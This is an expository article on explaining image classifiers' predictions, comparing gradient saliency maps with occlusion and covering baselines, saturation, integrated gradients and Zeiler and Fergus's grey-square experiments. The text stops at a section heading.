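# Attributing a neural network's prediction to single input values or to regions: gradient saliency maps, occlusion and their trade-offs

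## Scores for single inputs and scores for regions

An attribution method scores each part of an input by how much it matters to a neural network's prediction. Researchers use such methods mostly on image classifiers, where they can lay the scores over the picture as a heatmap. Two of the oldest methods, gradient saliency maps and occlusion, are still the usual points of reference. A gradient saliency map scores each number in the image separately, by how much a very small change in it affects the output. Occlusion covers a whole region, often with a grey square, and records how the output changes. The two methods can produce very different maps for the same prediction, and the reason is not obvious because they differ in more than one respect.

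Such methods are needed because a deep network's calculation is long and its inputs are pixels, which mean little one at a time. Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, contrasts deep networks with simpler models whose inputs are quantities such as age or heart rate and whose calculations a person can follow.

### What an image classifier computes

A network receives an image as a list of numbers, each of which is one input dimension. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, so it has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 input dimensions. An input region is a connected group of pixels that a method scores as one unit.

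The classifier turns this list into one number per class, the class score or logit. The last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. The probability of a class therefore also depends on the scores of all the other classes. With two classes at scores 2 and 0, the first has a probability of about 0.88. If the second score rises to 2, the first class's probability falls to 0.5 although its own score has not changed. So a method that tracks probabilities and one that tracks class scores can give different results for the same image.

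Much of the evidence on attribution comes from convolutional networks. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced a typical example, the VGG networks, which take an image of 224 by 224 pixels and score it for 1,000 classes. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position it multiplies the 3 by 3 neighbourhood by the weights and adds up the products. After two such layers, each unit depends on an area of 5 by 5 pixels, and after three, 7 by 7, so units deeper in the network depend on larger parts of the picture. Each of these layers is followed by a ReLU, the function max(0, z), which replaces negative values with zero. At five points, a max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each 2 by 2 block, which halves the width and height each time, from 224 down to 7.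 Three further layers combine the remaining values into the class scores.

ReLU and max-pooling make the network piecewise linear. A tiny change to the image usually leaves the same units above zero and the same values as the maximum in each pooling block, so the class score changes linearly. A larger change switches some units on or off, which changes the slope. Much of the disagreement between attribution methods comes from this change in slope.

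The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts the image into fixed squares and turns each square into a vector, called a token. Squares of 16 by 16 pixels give 196 tokens for a 224 by 224 image, each computed from the 768 numbers in its square. The model adds a vector for each token's position and then applies layers of attention, in which every token takes in a weighted mixture of all the others. Unlike a convolutional network, which has pixel neighbourhoods built into every layer, the transformer has to learn nearly all spatial relations from its training data. Distant parts of the image can affect each other from the first layer on.

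### Attributions, baselines and tests

*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives a general definition of attribution. For a network with N input numbers and C outputs, an attribution is a list of N scores, one for each input's contribution to a single chosen output, usually the score of the correct class. A method that scores regions fits this format if it gives every pixel in a region that region's score.

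The gradient is the list of rates at which the class score changes as each input dimension changes slightly. If S is the class score, g1 to gN are the entries of the gradient and d1 to dN are small changes to the inputs, then

S(x + d) ≈ S(x) + g1·d1 + g2·d2 + … + gN·dN.

A saliency map shows the size of the gradient's entries at each pixel, usually without their sign. Occlusion needs no derivatives. It scores a region by the difference between S(x) and S(x′), where x′ is the image x with that region covered.

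Most networks cannot take an image with a part missing, so to cover part of an image, the experimenter replaces it with chosen values, such as black or grey, called the baseline. Ancona and colleagues point out that any baseline is also a legitimate input, so no choice fully removes the ambiguity. With a black baseline, for example, a black cat and a missing cat have the same values. The argument for zero, the most common choice, is that an all-zero input often produces outputs near zero for every class. Ancona and colleagues call this choice reasonable but arbitrary. The colour that zero represents also depends on how the image is prepared. Simonyan and Zisserman subtract the average training colour from every pixel, so zero in their networks represents that average colour, not black.

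An attribution should be judged by its faithfulness, meaning how well it matches what the model does, which can easily differ from what a person expects. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, describe a photograph of a car on a road. If the classifier relies on the road, a correct map highlights the road, but that map would count as wrong when compared with a box that a person drew around the car.

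Two tests evaluate an attribution without human judges. The deletion test removes pixels in order of their attribution, highest first, and tracks the probability of the class. A steep drop counts in favour of the attribution. The insertion test adds pixels in the same order to a blank or blurred image, and a steep rise counts in favour. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) describes both tests as widely used and treats a high insertion score together with a low deletion score as the mark of a faithful explanation. Both tests share a weakness with occlusion, because they also feed the classifier altered images.

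### A small change, or a comparison with absence

"How much does this part matter?" can mean at least two things. One is: what small change would alter the score? The other is: what did this part contribute, compared with its absence? Ancona and colleagues call attributions of the first kind local and those of the second kind global. (Elsewhere "global" often refers to a model's behaviour over all its inputs. In this usage both words concern a single prediction.)

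Their example has no images in it. A linear model predicts a person's capital in ten years, C, from two investments:

C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2

The gradient is 1.05 for x1 and 10 for x2, so someone with a spare dollar should put it into x2, whatever the present amounts. Now let x1 be 100,000 dollars and x2 be 1,000 dollars. If the baseline is zero for both, x1 contributes 1.05 × 100,000 = 105,000 dollars and x2 contributes 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 dollars, for a total of 115,000. (The paper prints x2's contribution as 1,000, a slip that does not fit its own total.) The gradient ranks x2 first by a factor of almost ten, while the contribution ranks x1 first by a factor of more than ten. Both rankings are correct because they compare different quantities. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a comparison of methods for geoscience, notes in general terms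 that a sensitivity is an amount of output per amount of input, while a contribution is an amount of output.

In a linear model, multiplying each gradient entry by the difference between that input and its baseline gives the input's occlusion score. This conversion fails in a nonlinear model. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, yet replacing the input with a baseline of 0 would remove the entire output. This is called saturation, where a feature matters but changing it slightly no longer changes the output. The same could be true of each part of a dog when a classifier has more than enough evidence to recognize the dog.

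The answer to the global question depends on how contribution is measured. The geoscience paper uses the function sin(X1) + cos(X2) at the point (0, 0), where the output is 1. As in the investment example, the gradients (1 for X1 and 0 for X2) differ from the contributions, which are 0 and 1 when read off as the two terms of the sum. But if the contribution of X2 is measured by replacing its value with a baseline of zero, the score is 0 instead of 1, because X2 is already zero and the output doesn't change. "Contribution" is therefore well defined only once someone has chosen what counts as absence, and the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* warns that this choice has a big effect on the result.

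Some methods are designed to answer the global question with gradients. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight path from the baseline to the input and multiplies each entry by the total change in that input. The scores then add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness. Srinivas and Fleuret show that scores with this property can misrepresent local sensitivity, using a function of two inputs that equals x1 + 3·x2 when both are at most 1, and 3·x1 + x2 when both are above 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives (10, 6) at the point (4, 4), (4, 4) at (2, 2) and (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5). At all three points the function is locally 3·x1 + x2, three times as sensitive to x1 as to x2. Yet x1 gets the higher score at the first point, the scores are equal at the second, and x2 gets the higher score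 at the third, because the share of the path that lies in the other piece of the function differs between the points.

Srinivas and Fleuret also prove that no saliency map can, in general, both be complete and depend only on the linear piece containing the input. This is because a linear function of D inputs has D weights and one constant, while a map contains only D numbers. They conclude that some counter-intuitive behaviour is unavoidable in any saliency map. That seems right as long as people expect to answer both questions with one map. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) draws the practical conclusion that local and global attributions should be compared separately.

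Ancona and colleagues think that explanations usually call for global attribution, and that local attribution suits tasks such as finding a minimal change that makes a classifier fail. Their preference is sensible for someone who wants to know why a network labelled a particular photograph a greyhound. However, global attribution requires a baseline, unlike a plain gradient.

### Two choices that usually travel together

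Some attribution methods measure how the prediction responds to a small change in the image, and others compare the prediction with and without part of the image. Both kinds include methods that score single pixels and methods that score larger regions.

Ancona and colleagues use a form of occlusion called Occlusion-1, which sets one feature at a time to zero. On colour images they set all three values of a pixel to zero together, so the unit is a pixel rather than a single dimension, but this is about as small as occlusion gets. Gradients can also score regions. In *Gradient Weighted Superpixels for Interpretability in CNNs*, Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues (2019) divide the image into superpixels, which are groups of similar neighbouring pixels. They compute an ordinary gradient, which measures the effect of small changes to the input, and add up its absolute values inside each superpixel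 to produce a region map.

| | Single dimension or pixel | Region |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a small change (local) | Gradient saliency map | Gradients summed over segments, as in Hartley and colleagues |
| Comparison with a baseline (global) | Occlusion-1, integrated gradients | Occlusion with a square |

Of the two best-known methods, gradient saliency scores single input values and occlusion scores regions, partly because they need different amounts of computation. For a 224 by 224 color image, one backward pass yields all 150,528 entries of the gradient. Occlusion needs a new run of the network for every position of the occluder, so covering the pixels one by one would take 50,176 runs. Using larger regions at fewer positions makes occlusion practical.

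Hartley and colleagues also compared three ways of ranking the same segments. On the VGG16 network, they removed segments from the highest-ranked downwards until the network no longer gave the correct class. On average, this took 34.5 per cent of the segments with a random ranking, 14.2 per cent with the summed gradients and 6.9 per cent with LIME. LIME switches random sets of segments off, runs the network on each altered image and fits a linear model to the results, here using 1,000 altered images per photograph. Because the segments were identical, their size and shape cannot explain the gap between the summed gradients and LIME. However, the result is not clean evidence that LIME is more faithful, because the test favours LIME by removing segments, as LIME itself does to compute its scores.

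Even without gradients, the choice between pixels and regions matters because a region's score need not be the sum of its pixels' scores. Srinivas and Fleuret mention a bicycle, which remains recognisable when any one pixel is missing but much less so when a wheel is. Max-pooling gives a simpler example, a function that outputs the larger of two inputs. If both inputs are 1, covering either one with 0 leaves the output at 1, so each scores 0 alone, but covering both lowers the output to 0, so the pair scores 1. If the function instead outputs the smaller of the two, each input scores 1 alone, and the pair also scores 1 rather than 2. A joint effect that differs from the sum of the separate effects is called an interaction, which one score per input cannot represent. Ancona and colleagues prove that for the methods they study, including Occlusion-1 and integrated gradients, the input scores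 in every possible group add up to the effect of removing that group only if the model behaves linearly.

When a gradient map shows scattered dots and an occlusion map of the same photograph shows one compact patch over a dog's face, the difference may come from the size of the unit being scored, the size of the change made to the input, or both. Experiments since 2013 partly separate these effects. Some investigate what causes the dots in gradient maps. Others vary the occluder's size, what fills it, or whether its edges follow the outlines in the picture. Deletion and insertion tests rank the methods on convolutional networks and transformers, and studies with human subjects measure what people can learn about a classifier from the maps.

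## The gradient map of 2013

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) introduced the gradient saliency map in its usual form. They wanted to rank an image's pixels by their influence on the score of a given class. Their classifier was a convolutional network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet to distinguish 1,000 classes. It left the right class out of its five highest-scoring classes for 17.7 per cent of validation images.

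### From a linear model to a backward pass

Their argument begins with a linear classifier, whose score for a class is

S(x) = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wN·xN + b.

Here the size of a weight gives the importance of its input dimension, because raising x1 by one unit changes the score by w1 whatever else is in the image. (This is importance in the local sense, as in the investment example.)

Near any one image, a deep network's first-order Taylor approximation is also a linear model, with the entries of the gradient as its weights. These weights differ from image to image, and the approximation is accurate only for small changes to the image.

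The backward pass that computes these entries starts at the class score and multiplies slopes layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. A convolutional layer passes the slopes back through its weights. A ReLU passes a slope on if its input was positive and otherwise replaces it with zero. A max-pooling layer sends the whole slope to whichever input was the maximum. In the toy network S = 2·ReLU(3·x1 − x2), the ReLU receives 2 at the point (1, 1), so the slopes are 6 for x1 and −2 for x2. At (0, 1) it receives −1, so both slopes are zero.

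To turn the list into a picture, Simonyan and colleagues drop the signs and keep the largest of the three colour values at each pixel. A pixel with entries 0.2, −0.9 and 0.4 gets the score 0.9. The finished map therefore doesn't show which colour matters, or whether more of it would raise or lower the class score. Taking the maximum is a convention. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, add up the three absolute values instead, which would give 1.5. Simonyan and colleagues also average the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of the image, as classifiers of the time did with their predictions. Each map they published therefore took ten backward passes.

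### An earlier gradient, with its signs

Simonyan and colleagues acknowledge an earlier paper, *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009). Baehrens and colleagues defined an "explanation vector" for a single prediction as the gradient of the class probability, not the class score, and they kept the gradient's signs.

In one experiment, Baehrens and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a classifier older than deep networks, to tell handwritten twos from eights in images of 16 by 16 pixels. Because this classifier outputs no probability, they fitted a smooth second classifier to imitate it and used the second classifier's gradient. The two classifiers disagreed on 2 per cent of the test digits. For some twos, the gradient vector marked the strokes that the digit would need to become an eight. They then edited the digits in equal steps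 along the vector. Some twos turned into eights, but other digits never reached the opposite class.

The signs are easier to check in the chemical example, a classifier that predicts whether a compound causes mutations from counts of 142 molecular substructures. Nine of ten substructures already known to cause mutations had positive gradients across the test compounds. One of them, the epoxide group, usually had a positive gradient, but in almost all steroids its gradient was just below zero. Chemists had known since the 1980s that steroids are immune to its effect. A single importance score averaged over all compounds would have hidden this exception.

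### Locating objects with the map

There was no such prior knowledge to compare with for deep networks on photographs. Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with large gradients to lie on the object, and tested this by entering the localisation task of ILSVRC-2013, the yearly competition based on ImageNet.

An entry had to name up to five classes per image and draw a box for each. Under the scoring rule in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), an image counts as solved only if one of the guesses has the right class and the area its box shares with a true box is more than half the area the two boxes cover together.

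The procedure for getting a box out of a saliency map had several steps:

1. Take the pixels above the 95 per cent quantile of the map, that is the brightest 5 per cent, and fit a model of the object's colours to them.
2. Take the pixels below the 30 per cent quantile and fit a model of the background's colours.
3. Run GraphCut, a segmentation algorithm, which uses the two colour models to assign every pixel to the object or the background.
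4. Keep the largest connected piece of the object and draw the tightest box around it.

Simonyan and colleagues had an error of 46.4 per cent without training on hand-drawn boxes. The winner, *OverFeat* (2013), trained its network on such boxes and reached 29.9 per cent. Simonyan and colleagues' entry from the year before had also used boxes, but with older image features, and its error was 50.0 per cent. The improvement on that entry slightly overstates the map's contribution, since the classifier behind it had also improved.

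The 46.4 per cent error includes images that the network misclassified. If it missed the right class as often on the test images as on the validation images, about 18 points of the error come from classification and about 29 from misplaced boxes. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, give the method under test the true class, so only the box can be wrong.

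The colour segmentation matters more when judging the map by this test. Simonyan and colleagues explain that the map may capture only the most distinctive part of an object, so thresholding it might miss the rest. They therefore used the photograph's colours to extend the selection from scattered bright pixels to the whole object. As a result, the edges of the final box come largely from the photograph, and the map only has to place enough of its brightest pixels on the object to get the colours right. Doing that is an achievement for a network trained without boxes, but a much weaker one than outlining the object.

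Smooth maps also do less well at localisation than their appearance suggests. On the ImageNet validation images, *Towards Explanation of DNN-based Prediction with Guided Feature Inversion* (2018) reports a localisation error of 41.7 per cent for the gradient map and 48.1 per cent for class activation mapping, which builds a coarse, blob-like heatmap from a late convolutional layer. These errors come from comparing the maps with hand-drawn boxes, which does not measure faithfulness.

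### Saturation and the averaged gradient

Gradient maps are known for looking noisy, and later experiments trace the causes. Saturation is one of two other defects that would remain even in a clean map. For example, the gradient of f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is zero at x = 2, so a gradient map would leave x dark although x is responsible for the whole output.

Baehrens and colleagues had already described a version of the problem. The class probability can peak at the centre of a cluster of examples, where every slope is zero. They proposed using second derivatives there, which show the line along which the probability falls fastest but not which way to move along it. They conceded that this doesn't help where the probability is completely flat.

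Sundararajan and colleagues measured how common saturation is in GoogLeNet, a 22-layer convolutional network. They multiplied the pixel values of 30 random ImageNet images by a factor that rose from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original). The probability of the top class levelled off for every image, and for most of them it did so by the time the factor reached about 0.2. The class scores levelled off too, so the softmax alone does not explain the saturation.

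One of their photographs shows a reflex camera, which the network recognised with a probability of 0.9938. Most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. When the experimenters blacked out parts of those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966. They concluded that gradients fail to measure importance. This is true if importance means how much those pixels contribute to the prediction in total. But a gradient describes only the effect of small changes, and the blackout does not show that it was wrong about those.

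Their remedy was integrated gradients, which the same three authors set out more fully a year later. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the score of input dimension i, for an input x and a baseline x′, as

IGi(x) = (xi − x′i) · ∫ ∂F(x′ + α·(x − x′))/∂xi dα, with α running from 0 to 1,

where F is the output under study. For the saturated function, let the input be 2 and the baseline 0. The path is then 2α. The slope of f along it is 1 while 2α is below 1, which is the first half of the path, and 0 in the second half. The integral is 0.5, and multiplying by the change in the input, 2 − 0, gives 1. That is exactly f(2) − f(0). In practice a computer replaces the integral by an average over 20 to 300 points on the path, each of which needs its own gradient.

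The path that integrated gradients follows from the baseline to the input determines how it divides joint effects between inputs. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Along the straight path, x1 is always the smaller one, so integrated gradients gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0. An older method from economics changes one input at a time, in every possible order, and averages the results, which gives each input a score of one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these answers somewhat subjective.

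A more practical weakness is that the flat part of the path still affects the result. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, split the path at the point where the class score has completed 90 per cent of its rise. For the network Inception-v3, averaged over 2,500 images, this point came after 28 per cent of the path. The scores from the flat remainder were about 2.5 times as large in overall size as those from the steep stretch before it. By completeness, the scores from the flat part sum to only the last tenth of the rise, but large positive and negative scores can cancel in the sum and still all appear in the map.

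Maps from the flat stretch also looked noisier. When Miglani and colleagues removed pixels in order of their scores, the steep stretch alone scored 0.28 on their measure (higher is better), compared with 0.25 for the full path and 0.16 for the flat stretch. Building on this observation, *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) concentrates on the part of the path where the score changes, and *IG2* (2024) bends the path to leave the flat region sooner. Integrated gradients therefore handles saturation in the one-variable example and in the total of its scores, but in a real network much of the map's detail can still come from parts of the path where the output barely changes.

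### The same function added to every score

The other defect concerns which output is differentiated. Simonyan and colleagues used the gradient of the class score, not of the probability. In describing a companion technique, which generates an image with a high score for a chosen class, they explained that the probability of a class can rise merely because other classes' scores fall, and that they wanted to concentrate on the chosen class.

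Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) describe a problem with this choice in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. If we add any function g(x) of the image to the score of every class, each term e^S in the softmax becomes e^S · e^g, and the factor e^g cancels between numerator and denominator. All probabilities, and therefore all decisions, stay the same for every image. But the gradient of each class score changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything.

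An example with two inputs and two classes shows how far this can go. Let the score for "dog" be 3·x1 and the score for "cat" be x1, and build another network by adding 10·x2 to both. At the input (1, 1), with 0 as the baseline, the results are:

| | Original network | With 10·x2 added to both scores |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "dog" | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gradient of the "dog" score | (3, 0) | (3, 10) |
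| Fall in the "dog" score when x2 is covered | 0 | 10 |
| Gradient of "dog" score minus "cat" score | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Fall in the probability of "dog" when x2 is covered | 0 | 0 |

In the altered network, x2 is the brightest point of the saliency map, although it has no influence on the classification. Occlusion has the same problem if the experimenter records class scores, and so does integrated gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret extend the objection to tests that delete pixels and track the class score, and recommend tracking probabilities or accuracy instead.

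The last two rows of the table contain the reply. A difference between two scores is safe because g cancels in the subtraction. Probabilities are safe for the same reason, as the algebra in Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, makes clear. If p is the probability of the class, then

gradient of p = p · (gradient of the class's score − average gradient of all the scores),

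where the average weights each class by its probability. Adding g shifts both terms in the brackets equally. The gradient of a probability is thus a comparison of the class with its rivals. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the corresponding result for Grad-CAM, a method that produces coarse region maps: its map for a probability is a weighted sum of differences between its maps for class scores. Baehrens and colleagues, who had started from probabilities, were never open to the objection.

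Probabilities, however, can have gradients close to zero. With two classes, the gradient of p is the gradient of the score difference multiplied by p·(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. This factor dims all pixels equally, so a rescaled map looks the same, but Srinivas and Fleuret warn that random error left over from training can swamp such small gradients. Lerma and Lucas favour probabilities in general but allow class scores for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients. Neither choice has become standard in practice. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that current methods do not clearly distinguish between the two, and that gradient methods localised better with class scores.

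Srinivas and Fleuret also found a way to disturb the gradient that works even when the output is a probability. They add a very small, very rapid ripple, ε·sin(m·x), to the output. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the output moves by at most 0.001, while its slope can change by 10. Occlusion is not fragile in this way, because an occlusion score is a difference between two outputs and the ripple could change it by at most 0.002.

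In classifiers that nobody has tampered with, gradient maps tend to highlight objects, so training evidently does not add an arbitrary g. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the class score also reflects how typical an image is of its class, which the probabilities do not determine. If so, the gradient partly shows what would make the picture a more typical dog, rather than what distinguishes dogs from cats.

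To test this, they trained several versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Some versions had an extra training term meant to make the scores track typicality better, and one had a term meant to make them track it worse. They then replaced the pixels that each map ranked lowest with the image's mean value and recorded the accuracy. Maps from the networks whose scores tracked typicality better were best at identifying dispensable pixels, and maps from the network whose scores tracked it worse were the least good. The order held even when all the maps were used to explain the same ordinary network, so gradients from a different network could identify its dispensable pixels better than its own gradients did. This supports their hypothesis, though the extra terms also made the gradients smoother, which may account for part of the gain. They advise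 practitioners not to use gradients of class scores for interpretation unless the network was trained with such terms.

### What a region map cannot supply

Despite these defects, the gradient is more detailed than the scores from covering regions, because one backward pass gives a separate entry for every colour value of every pixel. A region that contains both an eye and the fur around it gets a single score, which cannot show which of the two the effect comes from. A gradient map has the resolution to show this, but only to the extent that its fine detail is not noise.

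The gradient also gives the direction of the smallest effective change. Simonyan and colleagues describe large entries as marking pixels that "need to be changed the least" to affect the score most. Suppose the gradient at an image with two input dimensions is (3, 4). To raise the score by 1, one could change x1 alone by 0.33 or x2 alone by 0.25. The smallest change that works moves both in proportion to the gradient, by 0.12 and 0.16, a total distance of 0.2 (the square root of 0.12² + 0.16²). With 150,528 dimensions, changing all of them together can shorten the distance far more. This is relevant to a known weakness of classifiers that Dabkowski and Gal mention: an alteration too slight for a person to notice can change the prediction completely. Covering regions with a square does not show where such an alteration lies.

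The signed gradient gives the direction of change, but the published map does not, because it drops the signs and two of the three colour values at each pixel. The direction is also reliable only for small changes to the image. Baehrens and colleagues computed it once per digit and kept changing the image in that direction, which may be one reason some of their eights never became twos. But their vectors did mark missing strokes on the twos, which occlusion could not have found because those pixels were blank and covering them with the background colour would not change the image.

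## The sliding grey square of 2013

Occlusion doesn't require access to a network's internals. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used it to test whether a classifier finds the object in a photograph or just uses the surroundings. A network might learn to recognise tennis balls partly by the courts they lie on.

Zeiler and Fergus used an eight-layer convolutional network that classified images of 224 by 224 pixels and was trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. They covered one part of a photograph with a grey square, ran the network, then moved the square and repeated this. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, say the square moved from left to right and top to bottom in fixed steps. Zeiler and Fergus don't give the size of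 the square or of the steps, so others can repeat the experiment only approximately.

Each run gave the probability of the correct class and the most probable label. Plotting these results by the position of the square gives two maps. Low values on the probability map mark the places that matter, the opposite of a saliency map. Later work usually maps the drop in probability instead, so that high values mark those places.

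Zeiler and Fergus also measured activity inside the network. Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a grid of responses called a feature map, and the network's fifth layer has 256 of them. For each photograph, they chose the fifth-layer map that responded most strongly to the uncovered image and summed its responses at each position of the square.

### Three photographs

Zeiler and Fergus published the results for three photographs. The 2014 conference version of their paper also lists every label that appears on the label maps.

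| Correct class | What the strongest feature map responds to | Where covering hurts the correct class most | Other labels on the label map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | The dog's face | The dog's face | Tennis ball, keeshond, Pekinese |
| Car wheel | Text on the car | The wheel | Racer, cab, police van |
| Afghan hound | Faces | The dog | Gordon setter, Irish setter, Australian terrier, vizsla, mortarboard, academic gown, fur coat, neck brace, ice lolly |

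The first photograph shows a Pomeranian and a ball. The top label remains "Pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but becomes "tennis ball" when the square covers the dog's face and not the ball.

In the second photograph the labelled object is the wheel, so the rest of the car counts as surroundings. The strongest feature map responds to the text on the car, but covering the wheel lowers the probability of the correct label most. This can happen because the later layers combine all 256 feature maps with different weights. For example, if a class score is 0.1·A + 2·B, and feature map A has a response of 10 and B a response of 3, removing A lowers the score by only 1, while removing B lowers it by 6.

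Zeiler and Fergus give the same explanation for the third photograph, which contains several objects. Bau writes that the feature-map results seem uncorrelated with the classifier's sensitivity. That description fits the car and the Afghan hound, but in the Pomeranian photograph both the feature map and the classifier are sensitive to the face.

Zeiler and Fergus conclude that the network is highly sensitive to local structure and is "not just using broad scene context". The first claim is well supported for these photographs, but there are only three, and the paper does not explain how they were chosen. The second is harder to establish with a small square, which can cover a dog's whole face but only a fragment of a lawn. If any fragment is enough for the classifier, covering them one at a time will never lower the probability, however much the classifier relies on grass. Fong and Vedaldi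 (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, call occlusion at fixed regions approximate and propose a method that accounts for the joint effect of several regions.

In an example from *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019), a network gave the correct class a probability of 0.832 for a photograph of a freight car. Covering part of the car with a grey square reduced this to 0.391. Greying out the background but leaving the car in place reduced it to 0.003. Either the classifier needed the background or it reacted to the large grey areas themselves, and one example is not enough to tell which.

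In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) removed objects one at a time from photographs shown to a network that recognises 205 kinds of scene. At each step they removed the object whose loss least reduced the score for the correct scene, and they stopped when the network got the scene wrong. The bed remained in 87 per cent of the bedrooms, a wall in 28 per cent and a window in 21 per cent. A bookcase remained in 96 per cent of the bookstores. Because this procedure takes away most of the picture at once, it is better evidence than the grey square that a few objects can be enough for a correct classification, although the network and task were different.

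### Why the maps are easy to read

Each value on a probability map is easy to interpret because it is the probability the network gives "Pomeranian" when the grey square covers that location. Fong and Vedaldi argue that an explanation is a rule for predicting a model's output, and that its meaning depends on how one varies the input. They object to gradient maps on these grounds. For example, a linear classifier's gradient map would be identical for a dog and a blank wall, but its occlusion scores would differ.

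A claim about an intervention is also easy to check. Fong and Vedaldi tested another method's heatmap, which highlighted the rear bumper of a truck. When they altered a box around the bumper, the probability of "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850, so the bumper was not supporting the classification as the heatmap suggested.

This advantage follows from the procedure itself, so no experiment is needed to establish it. However, the result describes the effect of covering the face with a grey square, not of removing the face. Agarwal and Nguyen point out that a real removal would reveal whatever is behind the object and leave everything else unchanged, which is rarely practical. The square hides the face but also adds a grey shape to the picture, and its colour can affect the result.

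The size of the unit probably helps too. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, argues that explanations should use units people understand, even if the model uses different ones. For images it suggests the presence or absence of superpixels, instead of three colour values per pixel. A grey square does not follow the outlines of superpixels, but in the three photographs it covered things that Zeiler and Fergus could name, such as a face or a wheel. They published no comparison with smaller squares and did not test the maps on readers, so the experiment does not show that the size of the square makes the maps readable.

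A low probability for "Pomeranian" could mean that the network now favours another class or that it no longer favours any. The label map shows that it now favours "tennis ball". *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain things, reports that people explain an event relative to another that did not happen, in the form "Why P rather than Q?". Here, "tennis ball" is the Q. Naming an alternative plausibly makes the map easier to understand, but the experiment does not show this, and testing it would take a study with human subjects.

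The label map can also mislead when read alone, because it changes only when another class overtakes the first. If covering a region lowers the probability of "Pomeranian" from 0.90 to 0.45 and raises "tennis ball" to 0.40, the label stays the same despite the large effect, but if the two classes start at 0.31 and 0.30, a tiny effect can change it. The probability map distinguishes these cases. Neither map shows whether the class score for "Pomeranian" fell or that for "tennis ball" rose.

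### The same part in five dogs

An occlusion map shows that a region matters but not what the network does with it. In a second experiment, Zeiler and Fergus tested whether covering the same part of different dogs' faces has the same effect inside the network. A convolutional network has no explicit mechanism for matching left eyes across photographs, but it might learn to do so.

Zeiler and Fergus took five random photographs of dogs facing the camera and covered the left eye in each. For each dog, they subtracted the network's internal responses to the covered photograph from its responses to the original, and kept only the signs of the differences. They then compared the dogs in pairs and measured how often the signs disagreed. For example, (+, −, +, +) and (+, +, +, +) disagree in one place out of four, which gives 0.25. A low value means that covering the part changes the responses consistently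 across dogs. They repeated the test for the right eye, the nose and random parts of the dog.

| Covered part | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random parts | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

At layer 5, the eyes and nose have lower values than random parts, which Zeiler and Fergus take as evidence of some degree of correspondence. At layer 7 the difference nearly disappears, which they suggest may be because the upper layers distinguish between breeds.

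Five photographs give only ten pairs, and each photograph appears in four of them, so one unusual dog could shift every average. At layer 5, the ranges for the eyes and the random parts are clearly separate, but those for the nose (up to 0.096) and the random parts (down to 0.090) overlap. The conference version of the paper omits this experiment.

Larger experiments soon gave better evidence. *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* (Long, Zhang and Darrell, 2014) used photographs of 20 kinds of object on which people had marked points such as eyes and noses. The researchers trained simple classifiers to name each marked point from a network's internal responses at that place. Classifiers using the fourth layer's responses were right 56 per cent of the time on average, compared with 51 per cent for the best version of SIFT, a hand-designed description of the surrounding pixels. For dogs the figures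 were 51 and 38 per cent. The method involves no occlusion, so its support for the conclusion about correspondence doesn't depend on how the network reacts to a grey square.

### The cost of sliding the square

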